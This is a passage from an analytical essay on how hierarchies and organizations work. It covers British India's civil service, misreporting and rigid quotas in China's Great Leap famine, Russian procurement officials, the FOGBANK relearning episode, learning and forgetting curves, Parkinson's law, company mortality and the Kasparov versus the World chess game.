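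Senior officers could then concentrate on unusual cases, as the experts do in Garicano's model. To take invented figures, if one person in a hundred brought a matter to the government each year, an average district would have 12,000 matters. If Indian subordinates settled 95 per cent of them, the other 600 would come to about three a week for each of the four ICS officers. If the subordinates settled only half, each officer would have about 29 a week.

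The ICS moved its officers to new posts every few years, which made it harder for them to build up private interests in a district. But an officer often left just as he was getting to know the place, while his Indian subordinates stayed. He relied on them to tell him which landlord was cheating or which village was close to rioting, and they could influence his decisions by choosing what to tell him. Collectors also had wide authority to act first and report later. This saved time, but their superiors often knew only what the collectors chose to report.

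Most early ICS officers had attended the best British schools, and they had to pass a competitive examination. But an officer's orders reached a million people because his position gave him the use of files, laws and police. An equally clever visitor without an official post could not have collected taxes. It is harder to tell how much the individual in the post mattered, a question economists have since studied in Russia.

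### When Indians stopped cooperating

Mohandas Gandhi, the leader of the Indian independence movement, argued that the British could rule only because so many Indians obeyed them and worked for them. In 1920 he and the Indian National Congress tested this by asking Indians to give up official titles and boycott government schools, courts and elections. Many students and lawyers did so, but most policemen, soldiers and tax officials kept working, and the government continued to function. Gandhi called off the campaign in February 1922, after a crowd at Chauri Chaura in northern India killed a group of policemen. The planned refusal to pay taxes had barely begun, so the campaign was not a full test of his idea.

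In August 1942, the Indian National Congress demanded that Britain leave India. The government arrested the movement's leaders within hours. Crowds cut railway and telegraph lines and attacked police stations, and in parts of Bihar and the United Provinces officials lost control of the countryside for a time. The government used soldiers to regain control, and India had unusually many of them because of the Second World War.

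Some people's cooperation clearly mattered much more than others'. A student who left a government college did the British almost no harm. A broken telegraph line could cut a collector off from help, and if his police fled he had nobody to send. The ICS had roughly as many officers in August 1942 as in July, and they were no less able, but in some districts they could do very little until the army arrived. If the army had refused to obey as well, the British would probably have lost the country.

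### Grain in the Great Leap Forward

In China, officials caused trouble by obeying too eagerly. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise farm and industrial output rapidly. A famine followed from 1959 to 1961. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates that the famine killed 16.5 to 45 million people, most of them in the countryside.

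By then Chinese peasants farmed collectively, and the state had banned private markets and private stores of grain. Each autumn it took part of the harvest for the cities, for export and for reserves. Peasants ate what remained in communal kitchens, and the government stopped them from moving elsewhere. If the state took too much grain from a village, the people there had almost no other source of food.

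### How the reports grew

He and Wu (2025), in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, trace the false harvest reports to fear. In 1957 the Communist Party began the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which branded nearly half a million people as enemies, many of them for criticizing official policies. In 83 counties whose records give the victims' jobs, an average of 60 per cent of victims were government officials. Many victims lost their jobs and were sent to labour camps, so the remaining officials had a strong reason to exaggerate harvests when Mao later called for a leap in output.

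Local officials competed to announce record crop yields, which people called "satellites". The party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, published hundreds of articles celebrating them. He and Wu found 1,888 high-yield claims in the paper from 865 counties, mostly made between 1958 and 1960. Mao praised the claims, which helped him silence colleagues who doubted his plan. An official who reported an ordinary harvest now risked looking incompetent or disloyal.

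Small exaggerations at each level of government can compound into a large one. Suppose a village harvests 100 tons of grain and its leader reports 110. If the commune, county, prefecture and province each add 10 per cent to the figure they receive, the reported harvest grows to 121, 133, 146 and then 161 tons. The final figure is 61 per cent too high (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61).

He and Wu cite estimates by the sociologist Andrew Walder that reported national output was 88 per cent too high in 1958 and 59 per cent too high in 1959. If five levels had contributed equally, each would have added about 13 per cent in the first year and 10 per cent in the second. The real exaggerations were surely less even, since some of the satellites were absurd from the start and some local leaders under-reported their harvests to keep more grain.

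Exaggeration in reports passed up a hierarchy can do more damage than control loss in orders passed down it. If each of five links loses 10 per cent of the intention that reaches it, 59 per cent of the leader's intention survives, and the loss can never exceed 100 per cent. But a reported total can be inflated without limit, and the leader cannot tell from the total how much of it is false.

Out of fear and ambition, most county officials reported figures that were too high. Honest mistakes, some too high and some too low, would mostly have cancelled out across some 2,000 counties. Statisticians call mistakes that tend to go together correlated errors. Collecting reports from more places does not help if the reports are all wrong in the same direction.

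### From reports to quotas

According to He and Wu, the state raised grain quotas to match the inflated reports. The central government told local officials to take 80 to 90 per cent of the surplus, which made the quotas very sensitive to exaggeration.

If a village harvests 100 tons and needs 70 for food and seed, its surplus is 30 tons. A quota of 85 per cent of the surplus takes 25.5 tons and leaves 74.5. If the village reports the same harvest as 110 tons, the apparent surplus is 40 tons and the quota rises by a third to 34, leaving 66 tons, which is less than the village needs. If it reports 161 tons, the quota is about 77 tons and only 23 remain.

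Officials who had boasted about a harvest could hardly admit that the grain did not exist. Many accused the peasants of hiding it, searched their homes, detained heads of households and denied them rations. Between 1957 and 1959, output fell by 13 per cent while the amount of grain the state took rose by 40 per cent.

### Fear and ambition

He and Wu tested whether fear made officials take more grain by comparing 1,389 counties with different numbers of Anti-Rightist victims. They counted a county as having lost too much grain if less than 165 kilograms per person remained for the year, roughly the official minimum ration for an urban adult. They estimated that a county with 226 victims was 11 percentage points more likely to fall below this line than one with 55. They also estimated average death rates in a famine year of 28 per thousand people in the first county and 26 in the second. The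 normal rate was between 10 and 13, so this difference is only a small part of the rise in deaths during the famine.

Counties with more victims might have differed in other ways, so He and Wu also compared counties on either side of the old front line of the Chinese civil war. The Communists had controlled the northern side for longer and had already purged many opponents there, so the Anti-Rightist Campaign was harsher on the southern side. Counties just south of the line also had higher death rates in 1960, though they were similar to those just north of it in population, grain output and climate. The comparison is fairly convincing, but coming under Communist control later might have raised deaths for some reason other than the purge.

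Ambition may have had a similar effect. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members. Alternate members had a strong reason to seek promotion, because full members had much greater privileges and power. Full members had less reason, because it was hard to reach the Politburo, the smaller body above them. Kung and Chen found that the excess procurement ratio was about 3 per cent higher under alternate members, which was associated with about 1.11 additional deaths per thousand people. They calculated that political rank alone explained 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

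These figures are no longer safe to rely on. In an *Expression of Concern* (2023), the American Political Science Review's editors warned that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, including inaccurate descriptions of some of the statistical models and wrongly calculated indicators. According to Kung and Chen, the original data are unavailable, so nobody can simply repeat the analysis.

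The editors referred readers to two later papers, one of them by Kung himself. In *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung (2014) compared officials ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, who should have been alike in most other respects. The gap in grain procurement between these two groups was three times the average gap between all full and all alternate members. This supports the original idea, but it is not an independent check. Few provincial leaders can have been close to the line, because China had only 24 provinces at the time.

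### A quota that could not adjust

Meng and colleagues proposed an explanation for the famine that would hold even if every official had been honest. They estimated that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had 2,329 calories per person per day. They put the amount needed to prevent mass deaths at 804 calories, and the amount needed for heavy labour and healthy children at 1,871. If these estimates are right, an overall food shortage cannot explain the famine, and some places must have had far less food than others.

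He and Wu's figures are lower. In their county data, average grain retention during the famine was below 165 kilograms a year, or about 1,620 calories a day at the 3,587 calories per kilogram that Meng and colleagues assumed. That is still twice the survival estimate of 804 calories, but that estimate seems very low for people doing farm work month after month. There may therefore have been less room for unequal distribution than Meng and colleagues thought.

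They also found that in the famine years, but not in other years, people died at higher rates in provinces that grew more grain per person. In a market economy, one would expect the opposite. In the Bengal famine of 1943, for example, many rural workers could not afford food from regions that had a surplus, and that kind of famine should be worst where harvests are poor.

Meng and colleagues blamed the way the Chinese state set its quotas. The state took a larger share from productive regions and fixed the amounts in advance, usually based on verified harvests at least two years old. They illustrated the effect with an example of two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain to survive. The government expects a bad harvest one year in five and sets quotas that would give all three the same amount on average. The figures below are in tons and are rounded.

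| | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Food after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Food after a bad harvest | 94 | 107 | 134 |

Even in the bad year, the country has 336 tons of grain and needs only 300. But people in region A starve because their harvest has shrunk by 50 tons and region B's by only 34, while neither region's quota has changed.

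To test whether this happened in China, Meng and colleagues estimated the harvest that planners would have expected in each province and subtracted the actual harvest. Officials had falsified many reports, so the researchers estimated actual output from weather, land and population. Death rates tended to be higher where the harvest fell further short of expectations. The researchers calculated that inflexible quotas explained between 32 and 43 per cent of famine deaths. The estimate is rough because they had to guess how planners would have projected old harvests forward and could not observe how provinces divided food internally.

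### Could honest reports have prevented the famine?

Meng and colleagues argue that an honest report in the autumn of 1959 would have made little difference, because the state had already set that year's quotas. If fear and ambition had been the main causes, honest reports should have lowered the quotas and saved many lives. They suggest that the state may have used fixed quotas because local leaders had reasons both to hide grain and to exaggerate their harvests, and a fixed quota gave them less to gain from doing either.

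The timing is hard to reconcile with He and Wu's account. If planners used harvest figures that were at least two years old, the exaggerated figures from 1958 should not have affected quotas until 1960, but the worst mortality came in the spring of that year. Either the state departed from its usual method during the Leap, or the exaggeration mattered less than He and Wu thought. The 40 per cent rise in state grain procurement is consistent with both explanations. When the state takes most of the surplus, a 10 per cent increase in the expected harvest can raise the quota by a third, whether that increase comes from exaggerated reports or from several years of real growth.

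Meng and colleagues found that a province's productivity predicted its famine deaths much better than its political zeal did. A one-standard-deviation increase in productivity was associated with a death rate about 0.50 standard deviations higher, compared with only 0.02 for their combined measure of zeal. But zeal is hard to measure, and one of the five indicators they combined came from Kung and Chen's data. Meng and colleagues regarded the two explanations as complementary, since exaggerated reports would have made inflexible quotas even more harmful.

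Accurate reports would have helped only if a leader had been willing to believe them. A committee of about seven people made almost all decisions about procurement, and Mao cut its meetings from two a week to six a year. The purges had removed many of the statisticians who could have projected the harvest. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, warned of a possible famine, but the leadership did not take his reports into account when it collected grain that autumn. It did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after many of the victims had died.

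After the famine, the government kept much the same system but cut its share of the grain harvest from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent in 1965. Output per person later fell by 5 to 10 per cent several times without causing another famine, although none of these falls was as large as the 15 per cent drop of 1959. Leaving peasants with more grain gave the planners more room for mistakes, and it was probably easier than getting every official to tell the truth.

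### How much do individual officials matter?

The ICS and the Chinese grain system each did so many things that one official's contribution is difficult to measure. Purchasing is easier to measure, because two officials can buy the same product, such as office paper, at different prices. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, used 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016 to find out how much of the difference in price came from the individual buyers.

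In these purchases, an organization such as a school, hospital or ministry worked with a procurement officer to hold an online auction. The organization described the goods and set a maximum price, suppliers bid anonymously, and the lowest approved bid won. To compare purchases of the same goods, Best and colleagues sorted the contracts into narrow categories using a computer program trained on customs declarations. They got similar results for medicines, which are easier to match exactly.

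An official who pays high prices might be bad at the job, or might work for a hospital that makes awkward demands. These explanations could be separated because many officials worked with several organizations. The average official in the data worked with 5.2 organizations, and the average organization with 4.8 officials.

Suppose Anna pays 100 roubles for a box of paper when buying for a hospital and 110 when buying for a school. The school seems to add 10 per cent to the price. If Boris pays 120 for the same box when buying for the hospital, he seems to add 20 per cent compared with Anna. The method then predicts that Boris would pay 100 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 132 roubles when buying for the school. With thousands of such overlaps, the method can estimate how much each official and each organization affects the price.

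This method could mislead if officials tended to move to organizations where they worked unusually well. Best and colleagues checked for this by following prices over time. When an organization switched to a more effective official, prices fell sharply, as one would expect if the official was the cause.

Best, Hjort and Szakonyi concluded that officials and organizations together accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in prices paid for the same item, about half each. An earlier version of their paper with the same title (2018) put the combined share at 60 per cent, so the estimate is probably sensitive to the method. In the published version, officials and organizations also accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in spending quality, an index of problems such as delays, cost overruns and low-quality goods. Officials and organizations that paid less tended to have fewer of these problems.

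The Russian state would spend an estimated 12 per cent less, or about $10 billion a year, if its worst quarter of buyers did as well as the buyer at the 75th percentile. This figure is a share of spending, not of the variation in prices. Some of the improvement would have to come from better officials and some from better organizations. A good official who moves from a hospital to a school brings their skill along, but the school's own practices still affect the price.

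The better buyers set lower maximum prices and attracted more bidders. Competition made a large difference, because a supplier received the maximum price without an auction if it was the only one officials approved. This happened in 22 per cent of purchases. Measures of corruption did not help predict which buyers did well. But a corrupt official and a careless one can pay the same high price, so the study cannot rule out corruption as a cause.

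Best and colleagues could judge officials' work from public auction records, whereas the Chinese planners had to ask officials how well they had done. Independent websites ran the auctions, and officials had to sign the contract for the published amount. Journalists have used the same records to investigate wasted money. Such records exist mainly for simple purchases, though, and a government would find it much harder to check a diplomat's work this way. The study also compares officials who already had jobs, so it does not show whether hiring more officials would lower prices.

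The value of a good official also depends on the rules. For part of each year, Russia favoured domestic manufacturers of certain goods. If a supplier of foreign goods won against a domestic rival, the state paid only 85 per cent of the winning bid. Auctions run by ineffective officials usually drew few suppliers, so the rule gave local firms that entered a much better chance of winning. More local firms took part, and prices fell by 12 per cent for the least effective quarter of buyers. The most effective quarter already had plenty of bidders and saved only 0.7 per cent, and some of the best buyers paid more.

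## How organizations lose what they knew

FOGBANK is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge made it in the 1980s and then stopped. In 2000 the United States started a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines, and needed more FOGBANK, but by then almost everyone who knew how to make it had gone.

### Relearning FOGBANK

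The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the government had kept few records of how it made FOGBANK and that nearly all the staff with expertise had retired or left. The government had also dismantled the factory, apart from a small pilot plant used for tests.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, knew about the problem from the start and planned three precautions. It would open a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and look for a substitute that was easier to make.

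The factory, the first that Y-12 had built in 30 years, opened about a year late after a dispute over safety rules. NNSA moved money from the pilot plant to other warheads. It dropped the substitute, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a proven record and partly because NNSA, having made FOGBANK before, was confident that it could do so again. The agency had already learned from an earlier refurbishment that such confidence is often misplaced.

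In March 2007 NNSA found problems in its final batches of FOGBANK. It made the material a priority for all its laboratories and plants, but the first refurbished warhead still slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The trouble cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice. NNSA was therefore paying to prevent a second loss of skill while it recovered from the first. The $69 million was about 2 per cent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the W76 programme to cost.

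NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe, in answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency admitted that retirements had made it harder to rebuild the factory, and called the new FOGBANK "as good as, if not better than" the old. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a recipe is of limited use without people who have followed it before.

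The delay was probably due mainly to the late opening of the new factory, not to forgetting. NNSA had expected to need two years to relearn the process, and it took about that long. The factory opened around March 2006 and was making good FOGBANK by the spring of 2008. GAO noted that the programme's delay was almost exactly as long as the factory's. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concluded that bad planning mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained staff. The Center had a stake in this, since supporters of new nuclear weapons were using FOGBANK to argue that the old ones could not be maintained. NukeWatch, another campaign group, likewise argues in *Curating the Stockpile* that the material only needed more attention.

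Los Alamos, which designed the warhead's nuclear parts, published its own account in 2009, which suggests that better records would not have solved everything. The people who made FOGBANK in the 1980s could make it reliably without fully understanding why their method worked. It depended on a detail that nobody had documented or controlled, because nobody knew it mattered, and the new team changed it without realizing.

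### Could a country forget how to build the bomb?

General Motors struggled to copy Toyota's methods because so much of what Toyota's people knew was tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that tacit knowledge is also crucial to designing nuclear weapons. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, their know-how would die with them, and anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to partly reinvent them rather than just copy them.

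Mackenzie and Spinardi draw their historical evidence from countries that tried to copy the first American bombs. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, they note that a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American project.

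Missing know-how only partly explains these delays. As the two sociologists acknowledge, the Soviet Union also had to build its plutonium factories in a country devastated by war.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers at Los Alamos and at Lawrence Livermore, the other American laboratory that designs nuclear warheads. The designers insisted that their computer programs, some of them a million lines long, did not remove the need for human judgement. Designers have an obvious interest in believing this. But the two researchers estimated that there were no more than a few dozen fully experienced American designers, so a few retirements could have made a real difference.

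The usual reply is that rebuilding something is much easier than discovering it. The rebuilders know that it can be done, have textbooks and better tools, and can skip the methods that failed. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept some of this. They did not expect textbook physics to disappear, and their findings did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude weapon fairly quickly.

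FOGBANK partly supports the reply, since NNSA had a working process about two years after its factory opened. But NNSA also had a pilot plant, some records and several large laboratories that had never stopped working on warheads. A country that had given up all of these would have a harder time. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one way to make disarmament difficult to reverse.

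Good records can preserve much of what an organization knew. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) cites the Rocky Flats Plant, a closed factory whose staff documented every process in detail, and says its own staff still use those documents. The Los Alamos staff are experts in the same field, though, so they can fill in what the documents leave out.

### A formula for forgetting

Economists usually study forgetting in factories, where they can count output and hours worked. They start from the learning curve: as a factory makes more units, each one takes less labour. In the simplest version, a factory's experience is the total number of units it has ever made. That total never falls, so this version doesn't allow for forgetting.

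To allow for forgetting, let K(t) be the factory's experience at the end of month t, q(t) the number of units it makes that month, and d the fraction of experience that survives from one month to the next. Then

K(t) = d × K(t−1) + q(t).

The labour needed for each unit, c, falls as experience, K, rises. This is often modelled as c = a × K^(−b), where a and b are constants. If labour falls by 20 per cent each time experience doubles, b is about 0.32. If d is 1, the factory forgets nothing and K is its total output.

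If a factory stops producing and keeps 75 per cent of its experience from each month to the next (d = 0.75), it has 0.75^12 ≈ 3 per cent left after a year.

Forgetting also limits how much a busy factory can learn. A shipyard that builds 10 ships a month and keeps 75 per cent of its experience from one month to the next can accumulate at most 10 / (1 − 0.75) = 40 ships' worth. It reaches 38.7 within a year, and even fifty years at the same rate would add little more. If its orders halve, the limit halves too, and labour per ship gradually rises by about a quarter, even though the yard never closes.

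### Ships, airliners and ambulances

The best-known evidence comes from the Liberty ships, cargo ships that American yards built during the Second World War. The yards are easy to compare because many of them built to the same design. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found that the yards' knowledge depreciated rapidly, and that measuring it by total output greatly overstated how long it lasted. The blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* (kingcnut) quotes a summary by the researcher César Hidalgo that gives the paper's estimate as a loss of 15 to 25 per cent a month.

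Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, built a new data set from the National Archives and found much less forgetting, which "may well be zero". One difference was that he could control for changes in what the yards were building. When a yard switches to a more complicated ship, its hours per ship go up, and in a model that ignores the switch, the increase looks like forgetting. Hidalgo reports Thompson's estimate as 3 to 6 per cent a month, which is hard to reconcile with zero, so it is safer to treat those figures as the upper part of a range.

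Some of the original learning was doubtful too. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) found that the impressive rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, was strongly associated with more machinery per worker and lower quality. Some of the ships developed fractures serious enough to threaten their crews. To the extent that the yard saved hours by building worse ships, its output per worker overstates how much it learned.

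Lanier Benkard (2000) studied the production of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. Lockheed built about 250 of them, and its output rose and fell several times. When orders dropped in the mid-1970s and production slowed, later planes began to need more labour than earlier ones had. A learning curve without forgetting cannot produce this increase. Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept about 96 per cent of its experience from month to month, or 61 per cent over a year.

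The table below shows what these rates would mean for a factory that closed for a year, if labour per unit falls by 20 per cent each time experience doubles.

| Kept each month | Based on | Left after a year | Extra labour for the first unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Argote and colleagues, fastest loss | 3% | 204% |
| 85% | Argote and colleagues, slowest loss | 14% | 87% |
| 94% | Hidalgo's account of Thompson, fastest loss | 48% | 27% |
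| 96% | Benkard | 61% | 17% |
| 97% | Hidalgo's account of Thompson, slowest loss | 69% | 12% |
| 100% | Thompson, if forgetting is zero | 100% | 0% |

The table's estimates of the effect of a year's closure range from none to a tripling of the labour needed. Benkard's estimate seems the most useful for a complicated product, since one company built a similar plane throughout and its output varied a lot. A loss of 39 per cent a year is still serious, and would reduce Lockheed's experience to 1 per cent of its former level in about nine years.

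The causes of the loss are less clear, and the evidence on staff turnover is mixed. Benkard thought that layoffs explained much of Lockheed's loss, but Argote and colleagues accounted for hiring and firing in the shipyards and found that turnover contributed little. People who stay can also get worse through lack of practice. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, tried to separate turnover from skill decay in ambulance companies and found that a sizable part of the loss came from the decay of individual skills. Copies of an AI model would not retire, but they could still lose knowledge that nobody had recorded.

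Some knowledge belongs to the workplace more than to the people in it. Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson (2013) studied a car plant that ran one shift for several weeks before adding a second. The second shift started with about as few defects as the first had reached, so much of what the first shift had learned must have been in the equipment and procedures. Procedures can decay too. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer and found that forgetting affected the gains from them.

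### Parkinson's Admiralty

An organization can keep its staff and records and still become less useful if more of its effort goes into running itself. C. Northcote Parkinson, a naval historian, made this argument in a satirical essay in *The Economist* in 1955. He called it Parkinson's law: "Work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion." His main evidence came from the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy.

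| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

In 1914 the Admiralty had one official for every 73 sailors, and in 1928 it had one for every 28. Parkinson concluded that the number of officials would have grown at the same rate if there had been no sailors at all.

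Parkinson explained the growth of administrative staff with an overworked official called A. A could share his work with a colleague, but the colleague would be a rival for promotion, so A asks for two subordinates instead. When these two become overworked, each gets two subordinates as well. Seven people now do what A used to do alone. They are all busy because they write to each other, correct each other's drafts and discuss each other's holidays. Brooks's programmers had the same communication problem, but they also had more code to write.

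The Admiralty figures are weaker evidence than they look. The number of large warships is a poor measure of the department's work, and a 1922 treaty had forced Britain to scrap many. By 1928 the navy also had more work to do on submarines, aircraft and radio. Britain had created a proper naval war staff only in 1912, and the war showed how much planning the navy needed, so the department may have been too small in 1914.

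The navy also gained only 2,878 officials and clerks between 1914 and 1928, while it lost 46,000 sailors. Officials and clerks rose from 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of everyone in the table, so even if all the extra ones were useless, the navy wasted only a small part of its payroll on them.

The data also do not support the precise law that Parkinson jokingly proposed, in which staff grow by between 5.17 and 6.56 per cent a year however much work there is. The number of Admiralty officials grew by 4.2 per cent a year, compounded. His other example, the Colonial Office, ran most of Britain's colonies and grew from 372 officials in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, or 8.2 per cent a year. Parkinson found this funny because the empire was shrinking. But the largest loss, India, had never been the Colonial Office's responsibility, and the office took on new work in economic development during those years.

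Most people who have worked in a large organization recognize Parkinson's official A. Parkinson blamed officials' self-interest, since a manager with more subordinates usually has more status and pay. The economist William Niskanen later argued similarly that the heads of government departments try to get the largest budgets they can.

An organization may also lose its purpose when nobody outside puts pressure on it. The Admiralty of 1914 faced a powerful German fleet. By 1928 that fleet was gone, and only another war could show how much good the extra officials were doing. A peacetime navy has no test like a company's profits, which eventually suffer if it hires too many managers, or the public record of the price a Russian hospital pays for paper.

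These explanations are compatible, because self-interest would give officials a reason to expand and weak pressure would let them. One could test which matters more by checking whether growth slows when a department faces a serious rival or a budget cut. Parkinson's Admiralty figures are not enough to test this because they cover only two dates, and either a steady increase or a wartime surge followed by cuts could produce the same totals.

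### Do companies grow old?

If organizations forgot their skills and lost their purpose as they aged, older companies should be more likely to fail. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Mortality of Companies*, using records of more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales under its own name, whether it had gone bankrupt or been bought.

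They found that the death rate barely depended on age. About half of the companies disappeared within roughly ten years of entering the records, half of the survivors disappeared in the next ten, and so on. At that rate, about 6.7 per cent of companies die each year, and about 31 of every 1,000 would be left after 50 years. The pattern was similar in every industry.

A company that has been publicly listed for 40 years seems to be about as likely to survive the next year as one that has been listed for five. An adult's risk of dying in a given year, by contrast, doubles about every eight years. This suggests that companies do not become frailer with age, as people do, or safer with experience.

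The forgetting formula offers one possible reason. If a company loses part of its experience every year, what it knows depends mostly on what it has done recently. Its experience levels off, so a very old company has little advantage over a middle-aged one. This is speculative, because Daepp and colleagues measured survival, not skill.

A constant overall death rate could also hide ageing in individual companies. Suppose that half of 1,000 companies are fragile, with a 12 per cent risk of dying each year, and half are sturdy, with a 2 per cent risk. In the first year, about 7 per cent of them die. Twenty years later, most of the fragile ones have died. If ageing has tripled the risk for the sturdy ones to 6 per cent, about 7 per cent of the survivors will still die that year.

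The study also covers companies only after they have sold shares to the public. Most companies never do this, and those that do have usually been in business for years. About a fifth of new American businesses close in their first year and about half within five, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so very young businesses are much more likely to close than slightly older ones. The constant rate applies to companies that have survived those early years.

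The death of a company doesn't always destroy what its people knew, either. Mergers and takeovers accounted for far more of the deaths in the study than bankruptcies did, and after a takeover the same staff may go on making the same product in the same building for a different owner. An organization can also lose knowledge when it is in no danger of closing, as NNSA did with FOGBANK, which it had to relearn how to make.

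## Crowds against experts in chess, mathematics and research

The people who relearned how to make FOGBANK lacked knowledge, which they could gain with time and practice. Talent is harder to replace. Chess is a good test of whether a large number of players can make up for having less of it, because ratings measure players' strength in advance and one very talented person can play against thousands.

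### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Microsoft invited anyone with an internet connection to play chess against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Kasparov played White, and the "World Team" voted on each of Black's moves. The team played the move with the most votes, and each pair of moves took 48 hours, according to Microsoft's *Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Challenges the World on MSN.com* (1999). Four coaches aged 14 to 19, who were among the best young players, each recommended a move. Voters could pick one of these or propose their own, according to Microsoft's *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999).

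The game began on 21 June and ended on 22 October, when Kasparov won after 62 moves. Microsoft counted more than 50,000 voters in all. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and many were weak players. The physicist Michael Nielsen reports in *Kasparov versus the World* that 2.4 per cent of the votes on one move were for illegal moves. Moves that experts thought obviously bad sometimes got up to 10 per cent of the vote.

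Even so, Kasparov had great trouble winning. On move ten the World played a queen move new to chess theory, which he called "a great move". He said he often could not tell during the game who was ahead, and that he had put more effort into it than any other game of his career.

The World Team's voting broke down near the end. Marko and Haworth (1999) give a detailed account in *The Kasparov-World Match*, though they write as members of the team. On move 51 an inferior move narrowly won, and some people boasted that they had stuffed the ballot. Microsoft replied that this was impossible. To show that it was possible, Martin Sims, a participant, then cast 5 per cent of the vote himself for a terrible move. According to Bean's *Chess Dispute*, Microsoft had also restricted voting to Windows users by move 58.

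On that move, an email telling the coach Irina Krush what Kasparov had played arrived late, and her recommendation never appeared on the site. The voters chose a move that the team's best analysts knew would lose quickly. Many then voted in protest to give away their queen, and Microsoft overturned that vote because of ballot stuffing.

The World probably would not have drawn even if the email had arrived on time. Later analysis suggests that the World, playing Black, could have drawn with a queen move on move 54 but pushed a pawn instead, and was theoretically lost from then on. Kasparov would still have had to find the win, which would have taken until move 137 with perfect play on both sides, and he did not find it in his first analysis after the game.

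### Fifty thousand players or twenty?

More than 50,000 people, with help from several grandmasters, lost the game to Kasparov. Nielsen still argues that the World Team played better than any of its members could have, and perhaps better than anyone in history except Kasparov at his peak.

Ratings help show how far above its members the team played. A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay put Kasparov 300 to 400 points above Krush, and about 150 above Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who advised the team. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) of the points. Krush could therefore expect 9 to 15 per cent against Kasparov, and Khalifman about 30 per cent. The same commenter put the median American tournament player at 1,000 to 1,100 points, some 1,800 below Kasparov. By the formula, that player would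 score about one point in 30,000 games against him, though the formula may not be reliable for so large a gap.

The World Team played far better than its typical member, but it is much less clear that it played better than its best members would have at the same pace. One game is also very little evidence, because a player with an expected score of 30 per cent against the champion will fairly often give the champion a long, difficult game.

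Thousands of weak players did so little harm because their bad votes were spread too thinly to win. A chess position usually offers around 30 legal moves. Suppose that 2,500 of 5,000 voters choose at random, and the other 2,500 split evenly between two moves that coaches recommend. Each recommended move gets over 1,300 votes, and each of the other moves gets about 83. Nobody has to identify or correct the bad votes. Voting protects the team from blunders in this way, but it can't raise the play above the level of the recommendations.

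Any further improvement had to come from the people who worked on the recommendations. Marko and Haworth estimate that 90 to 95 per cent of voters saw only the coaches' moves. The rest used a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts. Krush, who was 15, was the only coach who spent much time there. She collected the arguments for and against each line of play in a public tree of moves, so people could stop re-examining refuted lines. Nielsen reports that the World played her choice on every move from 10 to 50, even when the other three coaches disagreed.

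Krush had help against Kasparov. In *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), she says where many of the ideas came from. She found the new tenth move herself, and the English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman proposed the fifteenth. On the sixteenth, Khalifman changed her mind by emailing a correction to one of her evaluations. He also suggested the eighteenth, her favourite move of the game. While the game was going on, he won the world title of FIDE, the international chess federation, which was separate from Kasparov's. But someone who posted on the bulletin board as "Yasha" was the first to suggest the strong twenty-sixth move.

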